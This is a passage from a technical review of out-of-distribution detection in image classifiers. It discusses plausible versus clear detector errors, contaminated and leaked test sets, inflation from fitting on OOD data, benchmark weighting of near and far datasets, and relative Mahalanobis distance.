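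By the rough error rates, the detector needed about ten examples per class to match the person, so the experiment doesn't show that one example makes a detector better than people, although comparing 98.7% with 95.9% would suggest it. The experiment does show that the detector could avoid many errors on a task that people also find hard. Under the overlap model, where AUROC is 1 − e/2 and e is the share of CIFAR-10 images that are fully confusable, the final result of 99.67% would put e at only 0.7%.

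Some of the improvement may come from learning the datasets' labeling conventions. A few images of automobiles can teach the classifier which kinds of van CIFAR-10's creators tended to label as automobiles. That would resolve an overlap between definitions without improving the detector's ability to distinguish objects visually.

A second experiment used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions that can measure how well a picture fits a written label. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, CLIP separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 69.5%. When Fort and colleagues added the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as possible answers, the AUROC rose to 94.7%.

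For house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. CLIP is a different model from the transformer that misclassified digits as worms, so we can't tell how it would have classified those images. But the size of the gain suggests that very few house numbers are ambiguous once a model is given the right alternative.

### Whether a better detector is possible

The third step, that no detector could do better, is true when ID and OOD inputs are identical. But Li and colleagues give good reasons not to infer it from the failure of existing detectors. They argue that OOD detection is not "fundamentally difficult", and that most detectors do badly because they solve a different problem.

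Out-of-distribution detection aims to identify inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. A distance-based score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and an uncertainty-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Either score can be wrong about whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier that separates cats from dogs may be very confident about an airplane if the airplane has the features that distinguish the two animals.

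In one experiment, a network learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and then received pictures of dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely above chance. Its training had never required it to distinguish cats from dogs. Dogs are similar to cats by almost any measure, but most people would have no trouble with these images, so these are clear errors.

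Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the score. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and called it an oracle, because a real detector has no access to the OOD images in advance. The oracle's AUROC estimates the best AUROC any detector could achieve with those features. With ImageNet as ID and images from other classes as OOD, even the oracle made errors. But restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions in feature space raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

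They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, but it is irreducible only for detectors that use the same features. Another network might extract better features from the same image, and larger networks do reduce this error, though slowly. The largest network they tested still had an irreducible error of over 5%. This figure doesn't estimate how many images people would confuse, because the network may have discarded details that people can see.

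Fort and colleagues found a similar pattern in bacterial DNA when they tested whether a detector did better on bacteria that were genetically more distant from the training classes. With an older network and the Mahalanobis score, they found no relationship between genetic distance and AUROC, so that detector's errors can't be attributed to resemblance, at least as measured by genetic distance. With a pretrained transformer, AUROC rose from 64.7% to 77.5%, and the relationship became clearer. This fits the idea that resemblance explains more of the errors as a detector improves.

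A better detector can still be hard to build. Fort and colleagues drew their examples from the same classes that appeared in the test, but someone who deploys a detector often doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra OOD class. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD, because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

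In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit more realistically. They trained a classifier on 26 common skin conditions and tested whether it could flag rare ones, dividing 199 rare conditions so that none appeared in both training and testing. Without any rare examples in training, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 72.1%. Training with 68 rare conditions, each as a separate class, raised it to 79.4%, and combining five networks raised it to 83.0%. Examples of some unfamiliar classes therefore helped with others, but the problem remained far from solved.

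The third step thus conflates three limits. A detector may be limited by its current features, by not knowing which outliers to expect, or by the information in the image. Only the last limit makes an error unavoidable for every detector that sees just the image.

### Whether the mistake should count

There is good reason to make some allowance for unavoidable errors when comparing detectors. If a benchmark counts every accepted O as a failure, a detector can score higher by exploiting an irrelevant difference between datasets, such as how much of the frame a letter fills. A detector that uses only the shape will score lower, although it may work just as well on new handwriting.

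But even if the first three steps are true, they don't support the fourth, which concludes that such errors should not count at all. An unavoidable error can still do harm. Mistaking mpox (formerly called monkeypox) for chickenpox is an example, because the two rashes are easy to confuse.

*Human Monkeypox in Sierra Leone after 44-Year Absence of Reported Cases* describes an 11-month-old boy whose mother took him to a village health post in March 2014, where staff examined him for fever and released him. The next day, at a larger health centre, he still had a fever and a rash was starting. Staff made a presumptive diagnosis of early chickenpox and sent him home. He had mpox, which has an estimated death rate of 15% in children. Sierra Leone's only previous reported case was in 1970, so mpox was in practice an unseen disease that resembled a known one.

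The mistake was plausible by the definition used here, and even health workers who know mpox make it. *Waking Up to Monkeypox in the Midst of COVID-19* cites laboratory tests from Zaire between 1981 and 1986, in areas where people were familiar with the disease. Of 730 patients diagnosed with chickenpox, 3.3%, or about 24, had mpox. The mistake was understandable, but it was no less dangerous for these patients or the people around them.

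The rash is also only part of the evidence. According to *A Tale of Two Viruses*, mpox patients often have a high fever for one to four days before the rash appears, while chickenpox more commonly brings a low fever at the same time as the rash. Swollen lymph nodes also point to mpox. *Enhancing case definitions for surveillance of human monkeypox* compared 333 confirmed mpox cases with 383 confirmed chickenpox cases, and found that requiring fever before the rash plus at least seven or eight of twelve other signs balanced missed cases and false alarms better than the existing definitions did. A PCR test, which looks for the virus's DNA, can then confirm which virus the patient has.

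A detector that receives only a photograph of the rash can't use any of this. We might reasonably excuse the detector, but not the decision to rely on the photograph alone. Similarly, a system that reads whole words can often tell from the other characters whether a round shape is an O or a zero.

Several recent papers argue that inputs close to the training data matter most in practice. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), on apple leaf diseases, calls near-OOD "the most practically challenging regime". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), near-OOD inputs come from classes left out of training within the same dataset, which matches the clinical task of noticing a disease the model has never seen. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images and found that the best methods for ordinary photographs are probably not the best for medical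 images. An evaluation that ignored near-OOD errors would therefore leave out much of what a medical detector is for.

This objection is strong against excusing all near-OOD errors but weaker against making allowance for plausible mistakes, because the two groups are far from identical. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) tests detectors on what it calls adjacent OOD, where ID and OOD inputs share as many features as possible, such as the same face with a different expression. These images are extremely close to the training data, yet most people can tell a smile from a frown, so an error on such an image would usually be a clear mistake.

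The skin classifier is similar. Roy and colleagues took their correct answers from the combined diagnoses of several dermatologists, who evidently could identify most of the rare conditions, so confusing images probably don't explain most of the gap between an AUROC of 83% and 100%. Roy and colleagues also graded each rare condition by the worst harm it could cause if left untreated. That grade doesn't depend on how closely a condition resembles a common one, so a highly plausible mistake can also be among the most dangerous.

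Flagging every doubtful case also has drawbacks. *Clinical Mimickers of Mpox* describes patients with syphilis, psoriasis and other conditions whose doctors at first suspected mpox, and notes that prompt laboratory tests can prevent unnecessary isolation and hospital admissions. If the rashes in Zaire had been indistinguishable, no one could have caught the 24 missed cases from appearance alone without also flagging the other 706 patients. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how much a test costs and how much harm a missed case does, and neither depends on how understandable the mistake was.

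## Faults in test sets that pass for detector errors

A detector's answer can be right and still count as a false positive because the test set is wrong, as with the fox that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat. Such images distort attempts to separate plausible mistakes from clear errors. People shown the fox would agree with the detector, so its answer would be counted as a plausible mistake even though the only mistake is in the label.

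A test can count a detector's correct answers as false positives when images labelled OOD contain ID objects, or when the OOD set includes a class from the model's training data. A test can also hide real false positives if researchers fit the detector on examples from the same OOD dataset they test it on, because the detector may learn to recognise that dataset and still miss new classes from elsewhere.

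### ID objects in OOD images

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many common things that it is hard to collect photographs without any of them. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of eleven OOD test sets for ImageNet. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

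| Test set | Content | Images with ID objects |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | Other ImageNet categories | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | Other ImageNet categories | 41.6% |
| COOD | Other ImageNet categories | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Other ImageNet categories | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | Classes from an earlier ImageNet contest | 26.9% |
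| Textures | Patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Other ImageNet categories that fooled a classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping classes. For example, Places has a hayfield class and ImageNet has a hay class. The largest group in Species, fungi, mostly overlaps with ImageNet's mushrooms. In other cases the class is new, but the picture also shows something familiar. A photograph of a table knife may include a plate, and a picture in the "striped" class of Textures may show a zebra.

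Comparing class names can reveal overlapping classes, but not ID objects that appear in images from other classes. Earlier researchers had removed four overlapping classes from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but 20.0% of the remaining images still showed ID objects.

The effect on FPR95 is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of the OOD set that contains ID objects, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and f its FPR95 on the clean images. Then

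measured FPR95 = (1 − c) × f + c × a.

If the contaminated images are like ordinary ID images, a is 0.95, and contamination raises FPR95 by c × (0.95 − f). The increase is largest for a detector that makes no errors on clean images, where it equals 0.95c. On Species, such a detector would have an FPR95 of about 54% and an AUROC of 71.5%. The overlap model gives the same values for a confusable share of 57%, so neither metric can distinguish contamination from genuine look-alikes, and someone has to inspect the images.

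Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by removing the contaminated images from their samples. These are the FPR95 values for one vision transformer:

| Score | Species, all | Species, cleaned | Places, all | Places, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.2% | 40.7% | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% | 58.3% | 32.0% |

Cleaning left 172 of the 400 Species images. The Mahalanobis detector had accepted 198 of the 400, and 170 of those showed ID objects, so about 86% of its apparent false positives were correct acceptances. It accepted only 75% of the 228 contaminated images, below the formula's 95%, probably because many ID objects were small or partly hidden.

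Contamination can also penalise better models more. In one picture from Places, the transformer confidently identified a pole beside an empty desert road. Pole is an ImageNet class, so the answer was correct, but the test counted it as a false positive. ResNet-50, an older network, was not very confident in any class, so the test counted it as correctly rejecting the picture.

These faults can hide real differences between detectors. The Mahalanobis score was only 1.2 percentage points better than maximum softmax probability on all 400 Places images, but 7.9 points better on the cleaned images. The faults can also change which detector ranks higher. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the largest logit was a better score than a measure of the angle between features and class means on the full Species sample (61.0% against 62.7%, where lower is better). After cleaning, it was worse (37.2%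 against 32.0%). That reversal depends on nine of the 172 remaining images, so it's weak evidence by itself, and the wider gaps after cleaning are the more consistent result.

SSB-hard matters most for current comparisons because it is one of OpenOOD v1.5's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. If 41.6% of OpenOOD's version is also contaminated, a perfect detector could have an FPR95 as high as 40% on it. Since membership in the benchmark's near group depends on detector performance, contamination may be one reason SSB-hard counts as near.

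OpenOOD removes some overlapping images from its CIFAR tests. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, mention its deduplicated version of Tiny ImageNet but use the original 10,000 images, which they note makes the set slightly nearer to CIFAR-100.

### How NINCO avoids ID objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult OOD set for ImageNet without checking every image by hand, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem as the detectors being tested. They built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) by checking each image themselves. It contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. Species supplied 35 of the classes, and the rest came from sources such as collections of food photographs and pictures of nursing-home objects.

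They began by choosing classes that don't overlap with ImageNet's, using dictionary definitions and biological classifications. An ImageNet label often lists several names, and they excluded anything that fits even one of them. For example, the orangutan label includes the scientific name of the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan still fits the name "orangutan", so it can't be OOD.

They then looked at every image themselves. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, they showed a classifier's five most likely ImageNet classes beside each image. They removed an image if an ID object was even partly visible, if they couldn't decide whether one was, or if the OOD object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. They also released 2,715 clean images from the eleven older sets.

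Removing doubtful images makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some plausible mistakes, because other people might well get wrong the images that experts can't label with confidence. NINCO is therefore better suited to finding errors that a detector could avoid than to estimating how often plausible mistakes occur.

Errors on NINCO also vary in plausibility. A Mahalanobis detector accepted 98% of its Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often confused with ImageNet's sea lions. Most people would probably struggle with these too. The detector also accepted 84% of donuts, often as bagels, though Bitterwolf and colleagues consider donuts and bagels easier for people to tell apart. Even the fur seals can be identified, since a transformer trained on a larger set of ImageNet classes that included fur seals labelled 92% of them correctly.

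### A training class relabelled as OOD

A different fault can occur when researchers make an OOD set from part of a single dataset. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes an example with scanned documents. The OOD class was memos, a natural choice for a near-OOD test because memos resemble other office documents. But the network had trained on memos, and the same memos were among the ID documents used to fit the detector.

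The detector processes each document 25 times, each time with a different set of the network's attention heads (the parts that relate pieces of the input to one another) switched off. It records how the features change and computes the Mahalanobis distance between this record and the records of ID documents. Its AUROC was 32.6%, below the 50% of random guessing. Two detectors that used the network's features directly also did badly, with AUROCs of 55.5% for the Mahalanobis score and 63.4% for the distance to the nearest training features.

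We should expect AUROCs near 50% when the "OOD" class is really ID. If we kept the detector fixed and treated each of several equally common training classes as OOD in turn, the AUROCs would average exactly 50%, because the two AUROCs for any pair of classes, with each treated as OOD against the other, add up to 100%. A class near the centre of the training data would have an AUROC below 50%, and an unusual class would have one above 50%. The memos were apparently more typical of the training data than most of the other documents.

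Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. Replacing memos with advertisements, which the network had never trained on, raised the AUROC to 93.6%. Retraining the network without memos and then testing it on memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%. The same procedure with three other document types gave AUROCs between 81.8% and 89.1%, and the problem also disappeared in 15 retrained text classifiers.

### A test for leaked classes

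A classifier given labelled examples of a leaked class should recognise it easily, because the network learned to tell that class apart from the other training classes. The class should be hard to recognise for an unsupervised detector, which here means one that uses only ID data, because that data includes examples of the class. In the memo test, a simple linear classifier with labels had an AUROC of 100% in all five training runs.

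Balachandran turned this contrast into a test. It flags a possible leak if the labelled classifier has an AUROC of at least 95% and the better of two unsupervised detectors, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, stays below 65%. The thresholds come from the memo example. To validate them, Balachandran trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then built 52 settings in which it was known whether a class had leaked:

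| Setting | Number | Best unsupervised AUROC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training class left in the detector's ID data | 20 | 25–78% | 18 |
| Same class removed from the detector's ID data | 20 | 81–100% | 0 |
| Images from another dataset | 12 | 64–100% | 1 |

The test therefore detected 18 of 20 leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean settings. It missed CIFAR-10's cats on both networks, because cats were unusual enough to look partly OOD even when the detector's ID data included them. The false alarm was CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50, a difficult pair whose AUROCs of 95.3% and 63.5% were only just inside the limits.

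These results are promising but not conclusive. The 52 settings share four networks, so they aren't independent. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of leaks caught runs from 70% to 97%. The test also works less well on the leak that inspired it. With the network's ordinary features, which the validation also used, it flagged the memos in only two of five runs, so a test set that passes could still contain a leak.

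Comparing the first two rows of the table gives better evidence and doesn't require retraining the network. If removing the suspected class from the detector's ID data raises AUROC sharply, the class was probably a leak. However, the new AUROC doesn't show how the detector would handle a class the network had never seen, because the network still learned to recognise this one. Estimating that requires retraining the network without the class.

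Balachandran also applied the test to 24 standard pairs of image datasets. It flagged only the difficult CIFAR pair again, so the leak doesn't seem to affect the usual practice of taking ID and OOD images from different datasets. The risk is greater for researchers who divide the classes of one dataset themselves.

Balachandran contrasts the test with a measure by Ascarate and colleagues (2026), who study held-out classes that overlap with normal data in a network's features. Their measure is the share of each OOD input's most similar examples that are ID. In Balachandran's reimplementation, it averaged 8.7% for leaked classes and 9.4% for clean ones, so it did not distinguish them. The leaked classes formed separate clusters, so most of the examples similar to a leaked input came from its own class. But all 20 leaks were of the kind that Balachandran's test is designed to detect. The comparison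 doesn't show which method would more reliably detect a different problem, a class that is mixed in with ID data.

### Readable with labels but missed without them

The title of Balachandran's preprint refers to the results that remained after the leak was corrected. Across 19 clean settings with images, text and documents, the labelled classifier had AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and unsupervised detectors usually did worse. An unsupervised detector can measure how far an input is from the ID data, but it has no information about the direction in which the new class lies. The labelled classifier learns that direction from examples.

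"Not detectable" is too strong for most of these results. The gap was 0.1 percentage points for SVHN against CIFAR-10, and between 2 and 10 points for most near-OOD pairs. After retraining, the best unsupervised detector had an AUROC of 93.7% on memos, compared with 98.5% for the labelled classifier. The large exception was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the figures were 59.5% and 88.2%.

In an earlier version of the preprint, Balachandran claimed that the gap grows as OOD data get nearer. Balachandran retracted this because the measure of nearness was itself a detector's score, which made the argument circular. With an independent measure of distance, the correlation almost disappeared.

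As in Fort and colleagues' experiment with labelled examples, the features contained information that the unsupervised detectors missed. Several detectors missed it here, so their agreement is poor evidence that an input is ambiguous.

### Detectors that learn to recognise a dataset

Some detectors use OOD examples to choose a setting or learn weights. The strongest Mahalanobis result in the first section came from such a method, with separate weights for each OOD dataset. Researchers normally test these detectors on images they didn't use for fitting. But if those images come from the same dataset as the fitting examples, a detector may succeed by recognising what is peculiar to that dataset.

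Lee and Kang measured how much this matters. They split each OOD dataset in half and scored every detector on the second half under two conditions. In one, the detector had learned from the first half of the same dataset. In the other, it had learned only from other OOD datasets. They call the difference inflation:

inflation = average over datasets of (AUROC after fitting on the same dataset − AUROC after fitting on the others).

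They used 11 networks and five OOD datasets for ImageNet, and six network designs and six OOD datasets for CIFAR-100. As a baseline, they used a score that combines two Mahalanobis-based quantities and needs no OOD examples. The table shows AUROC:

| What the detector learns from | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, other datasets | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
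| No OOD data | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| 13 summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| All features, linear model | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |
| All features, neural network | 99.1% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 74.5% |

On ImageNet, the linear model seemed to improve AUROC by 9.8 percentage points, but the gain was only 2.5 points when the OOD dataset was new to it. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points became a loss of 6.1. FPR95 changed even more, rising from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100. The usual test missed most of the false positives that the detector would make on images from a new source.

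Using OOD data isn't always a problem. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set caused almost no inflation on either benchmark. Fitting on more OOD datasets also reduced inflation, which was still falling at the largest number of datasets available.

Lee and Kang tested what the detectors had learned by giving them the distances from each image to all the class means. In one version, the distances stayed in class order, so a detector could learn that a certain OOD dataset tends to be close to a certain class. In the other, they sorted the distances by size, which removed that information but kept the same numbers. On ImageNet, inflation was 8.3 points with the distances in class order and 3.1 points with them sorted. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8 points.

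This suggests the detectors mostly learned which known classes a dataset resembles. "Dataset identity" can therefore include what the pictures show as well as their style or format. A detector trained to reject plants may do well on other pictures of plants and badly on unfamiliar machines, even if all the photographs share a style.

For a linear detector, the effect has a simple formula. Let Δ_t be the shift from the average ID features to the average features of OOD dataset t, measured in units that account for how much features vary. Let θ_t be the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. The loss of separation from fitting on the others is

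‖Δ_t‖ × (1 − cos θ_t).

Suppose the new dataset is 3 standard deviations from the ID data, but in a direction 60 degrees away from the one the detector learned. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so the separation along the learned direction is 1.5 standard deviations instead of 3. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC falls from 98.3% to 85.6%. It would not fall if all OOD datasets lay in the same direction. Across 274 combinations of networks and inputs for ImageNet, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation.

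The experiments cover only detectors fitted with OOD data, but a detector fitted on ID data alone can also benefit from irrelevant differences between datasets, such as how EMNIST and MNIST characters are framed. The labelled classifiers in Balachandran's work could also have used such differences when ID and OOD examples came from different sources. Such differences can't explain the classifiers' success on memos, because the memos come from the same collection as the other documents.

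### OOD images from inside ImageNet

One way to avoid differences between datasets is to take OOD images from the ID dataset itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) did this by looking for labelling errors in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. People checked every image, which addresses the problem of ID objects in the OOD set. All the images also went through ImageNet's original selection process, which addresses the problem of dataset identity.

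Two annotators independently examined each of 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. They had help from a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined them to discuss disagreements. They accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed and found no ImageNet object anywhere in it. One accepted image, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray, showed a fish called a Denison barb.

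Only 655 images passed, while 962 contained an ImageNet object and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that the earlier project had explicitly marked as showing no ImageNet class, 197 showed one. A single round of human labeling is evidently not enough to rule out contamination in difficult images.

The 655 images are very hard for current detectors. No combination of model and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had an FPR95 below 51%, and the lowest among classifiers trained on ImageNet labels was 64.4%. The way the images were selected may explain this, while contamination is an unlikely explanation. The people who checked ImageNet's labels had already misjudged every picture, and 358 of the pictures show close relatives of the labelled class, such as a different breed. Many of the detectors' errors may therefore be plausible mistakes, and the results are weak evidence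 of how often detectors would fail on a more ordinary sample of new classes.

The benchmark may also contain a mild form of the leak that Balachandran describes, because ImageNet's training labels probably contain similar errors. If some training pictures labelled "electric ray" also show barbs, the network has learned to treat barbs as ID. Checking the validation images can't rule this out.

### Near, far and farther objects

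ID objects cause a similar problem in object detection, where a model draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined the standard OOD benchmark for this task, which counts every object a model finds in the OOD images as an error, on the assumption that these images contain no ID objects. But many of them contain people or dining tables, which are ID classes, so a model could lose points for finding them correctly.

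They removed these images, first using existing labels and then checking the rest by hand. They also added new images and grouped the resulting set by similarity to the training data. For a model trained on Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes of common objects, near images show things that resemble one of those classes, such as foxes (similar to dogs), zebras (horses) and beds (couches). Far images show nothing that resembles a class. For models trained on BDD100k, a set of driving scenes, the OOD images are called "farther" because they are even less similar to the training data.

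| Training data | Group | Images from COCO | Images from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Near | 1,174 | 908 |
| Pascal VOC | Far | 938 | 1,179 |
| BDD100k | Farther | 1,873 | 1,695 |

The old benchmark also left out many failures. If a model found nothing in an image, that image had no effect on AUROC or FPR95, so a model could overlook an unknown animal on the road without its score getting worse. In one OOD set, models found nothing in up to 59% of the images. Montoya and colleagues therefore also measure how many unknown objects a model finds and how many it mistakes for an ID class. They report that models find near-OOD objects more easily than far-OOD ones but also confuse them with ID objects more often.

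### Checks before calling a false positive plausible

Before asking whether people would make the same mistake as the detector, evaluators should confirm that it made one. They should search the whole image, including the background, for ID objects and compare what they find with the full definition of each class. In the Species sample, this check reduces the Mahalanobis detector's apparent false positives from 198 to 28. The other 170 are correct answers and should be removed from the count, because treating them as plausible mistakes would greatly exaggerate how many of the detector's errors are understandable.

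The evaluator also has to confirm that the OOD class is absent from both the network's training data and the detector's ID data. Asking people about the images won't reveal an overlap. People told that memos are not a known class would call an accepted memo a clear error, even though the detector was right to accept it. Training records are the best evidence. If they are incomplete, an AUROC near or below 50% is a reason to refit the detector without the suspected class, although bias towards simple images can also cause an AUROC that low.

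If the detector used any OOD examples, its false positives should come from a dataset it wasn't fitted on. Otherwise the list of errors will be too short and may leave out the kinds of image the detector would fail on elsewhere. For detectors fitted on ID data alone, the ID and OOD images should at least go through the same cropping, resizing and compression.

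## How the choice of near or far inputs changes which detector wins

Even with correct labels and separate test data, the ranking of detectors depends on which OOD datasets the test includes. Benchmarks usually average results over several datasets, so a small change in the mix can put a different detector ahead.

### What an overall score averages

In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 detectors on the ImageNet benchmark of OpenOOD v1.5, which groups datasets into near and far by how hard they are to detect. The table shows the AUROCs on a ResNet-50 of two detectors, maximum softmax probability and KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training features.

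| OOD dataset | Maximum softmax probability | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.09% | 59.47% |
| NINCO (near) | 79.95% | 77.66% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 88.41% | 86.70% |
| Textures (far) | 82.43% | 97.53% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 84.86% | 86.67% |
| Near average | 76.02% | 68.56% |
| Far average | 85.23% | 90.30% |
| Overall | 81.55% | 81.61% |

The overall figures are almost the same, although KNN is 7.5 percentage points worse on near datasets and 5.1 points better on far ones. The overall figure is the mean of the five datasets, so the size of each group sets its weight:

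overall = 0.4 × near + 0.6 × far.

If the benchmark had a third near dataset and the group averages stayed the same, maximum softmax probability would lead by 1.2 points. With only one near dataset, KNN would lead by 1.9 points. Zhang and colleagues report a different near AUROC for KNN on this network, 71.1%, probably because they used different settings. That figure would put KNN about a point ahead overall, though in their results it is still worse on near datasets and better on far ones.

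The average is the AUROC we would get if each OOD image were equally likely to come from any of the five datasets, so it describes a setting in which 40% of unfamiliar inputs are near-OOD. If near-OOD inputs are more common than far-OOD inputs in practice, as Winkens and colleagues argue, they should get more weight in the average.

Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so each OOD dataset gets its own threshold and their average FPR95 doesn't describe a detector's performance at any single threshold. The comparisons below use AUROC, which avoids this problem.

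Group averages also hide differences between datasets. KNN's lead on the far group comes almost entirely from Textures, where it is 15.1 points ahead. It is 1.8 points ahead on OpenImage-O and 1.7 points behind on iNaturalist. The near-group average weights SSB-hard and NINCO equally, although SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images. Weighting by the number of images would lower the near AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 76.0% to 72.9%.

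### Differences within the CIFAR-10 groups

Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, list results for each OOD dataset with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near, and the other four are far. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.2% | 88.9% | 92.6% | 91.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
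| Mahalanobis | 83.6% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 91.2% | 92.7% | 84.9% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 61.3% | 59.6% | 99.2% | 66.6% | 77.4% | 52.5% |
| LogitNorm | 91.0% | 93.7% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.5% | 99.1% | 90.2% | 99.6% | 97.6% | 96.6% |

The Mahalanobis ensemble, which combines distances from several layers of the network, gives the most extreme results. It separates MNIST digits from CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly but does little better than chance on CIFAR-100. Denipitiyage and colleagues report an FPR95, which by their definition is the share of these outside images that the detector accepts, of 1.30% on MNIST and 91.87% on CIFAR-100.

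That reading may be wrong. The ensemble's average AUROCs match those of Zhang and colleagues to two decimal places, so its FPR95 values may come from the same benchmark, which counts rejected ID images instead. The AUROCs of 99.2% and 61.3% show the same contrast without this ambiguity.

The ensemble's AUROC on Places365, a far dataset, is only 52.5%, lower than on either near dataset, so the ensemble is not good at far-OOD detection in general. A likely explanation is that early layers respond to simple properties such as flat black backgrounds, which distinguish MNIST from photographs but not one set of photographs from another.

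Its AUROC on SVHN is also much lower than the 99.1% Lee and colleagues reported for a similar method. They used a different network and fitted the layer weights separately for each OOD dataset. Zhang and colleagues instead choose settings on validation images whose classes don't appear in the OOD test sets.

Outlier exposure and LogitNorm, which keeps the overall size of the logits fixed during training, average nearly the same over the six datasets, at 95.6% and 95.3%. Outlier exposure has the higher average on the near datasets. It is 5.4 points better on Tiny ImageNet, although LogitNorm is slightly better on CIFAR-100. But on MNIST, outlier exposure is 8.9 points worse than LogitNorm, and even maximum softmax probability beats it.

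The training outliers probably explain this pattern. Zhang and colleagues take them from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appear in the OOD test sets. They note that these images still resemble Tiny ImageNet, and that outlier exposure mainly helps when the test images resemble the training outliers. A high average score on near datasets may therefore not carry over to a different near dataset.

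### Why Mahalanobis distance can miss near inputs

Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction of feature space, including directions that don't help distinguish the classes. This makes it sensitive to inputs that differ from the training data in many small ways. But it can miss an input that differs in only one important way, because ordinary variation in the other directions can outweigh that difference.

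Suppose features have 101 independent directions, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The class means are the same in 100 of these directions and differ only in the last, where neighbouring means are 6 units apart. Those 100 shared directions add about 100 to an ID input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 14.

A near-OOD input might look ordinary in all the shared directions but lie halfway between two classes in the last one. That direction adds 9 to its squared distance, compared with about 1 for an ID input. The difference of 8 is small compared with the standard deviation of 14, so the AUROC is only about 65%. But about 0.3% of ID inputs are that far from their class mean in the last direction, so this direction alone would separate near-OOD from ID inputs almost perfectly.

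A far-OOD input might instead be off by 1 unit in every shared direction and look ordinary in the last direction. Each deviation is unremarkable on its own, but together they add 100 to the squared distance, and the AUROC is above 99.9%.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, regardless of class. Let D_c(x) be the squared distance to class c, with mean μ_c and the shared covariance Σ. The background distance uses the overall mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0:

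D_0(x) = (f(x) − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_0).

The relative Mahalanobis score is

R(x) = max_c −[D_c(x) − D_0(x)].

We can derive it from a likelihood ratio. The log density of a Gaussian is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant. If p_c is the Gaussian for class c and p_0 is the background Gaussian, then

log p_c(x) − log p_0(x) = −½[D_c(x) − D_0(x)] + constant.

The constant is the same for every class because all classes share one covariance matrix. R therefore ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio of the best-fitting class to the background. This is the same idea as the background model for images, applied to features.

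The overall covariance is the variation within classes plus the variation between class means:

Σ_0 = Σ + B.

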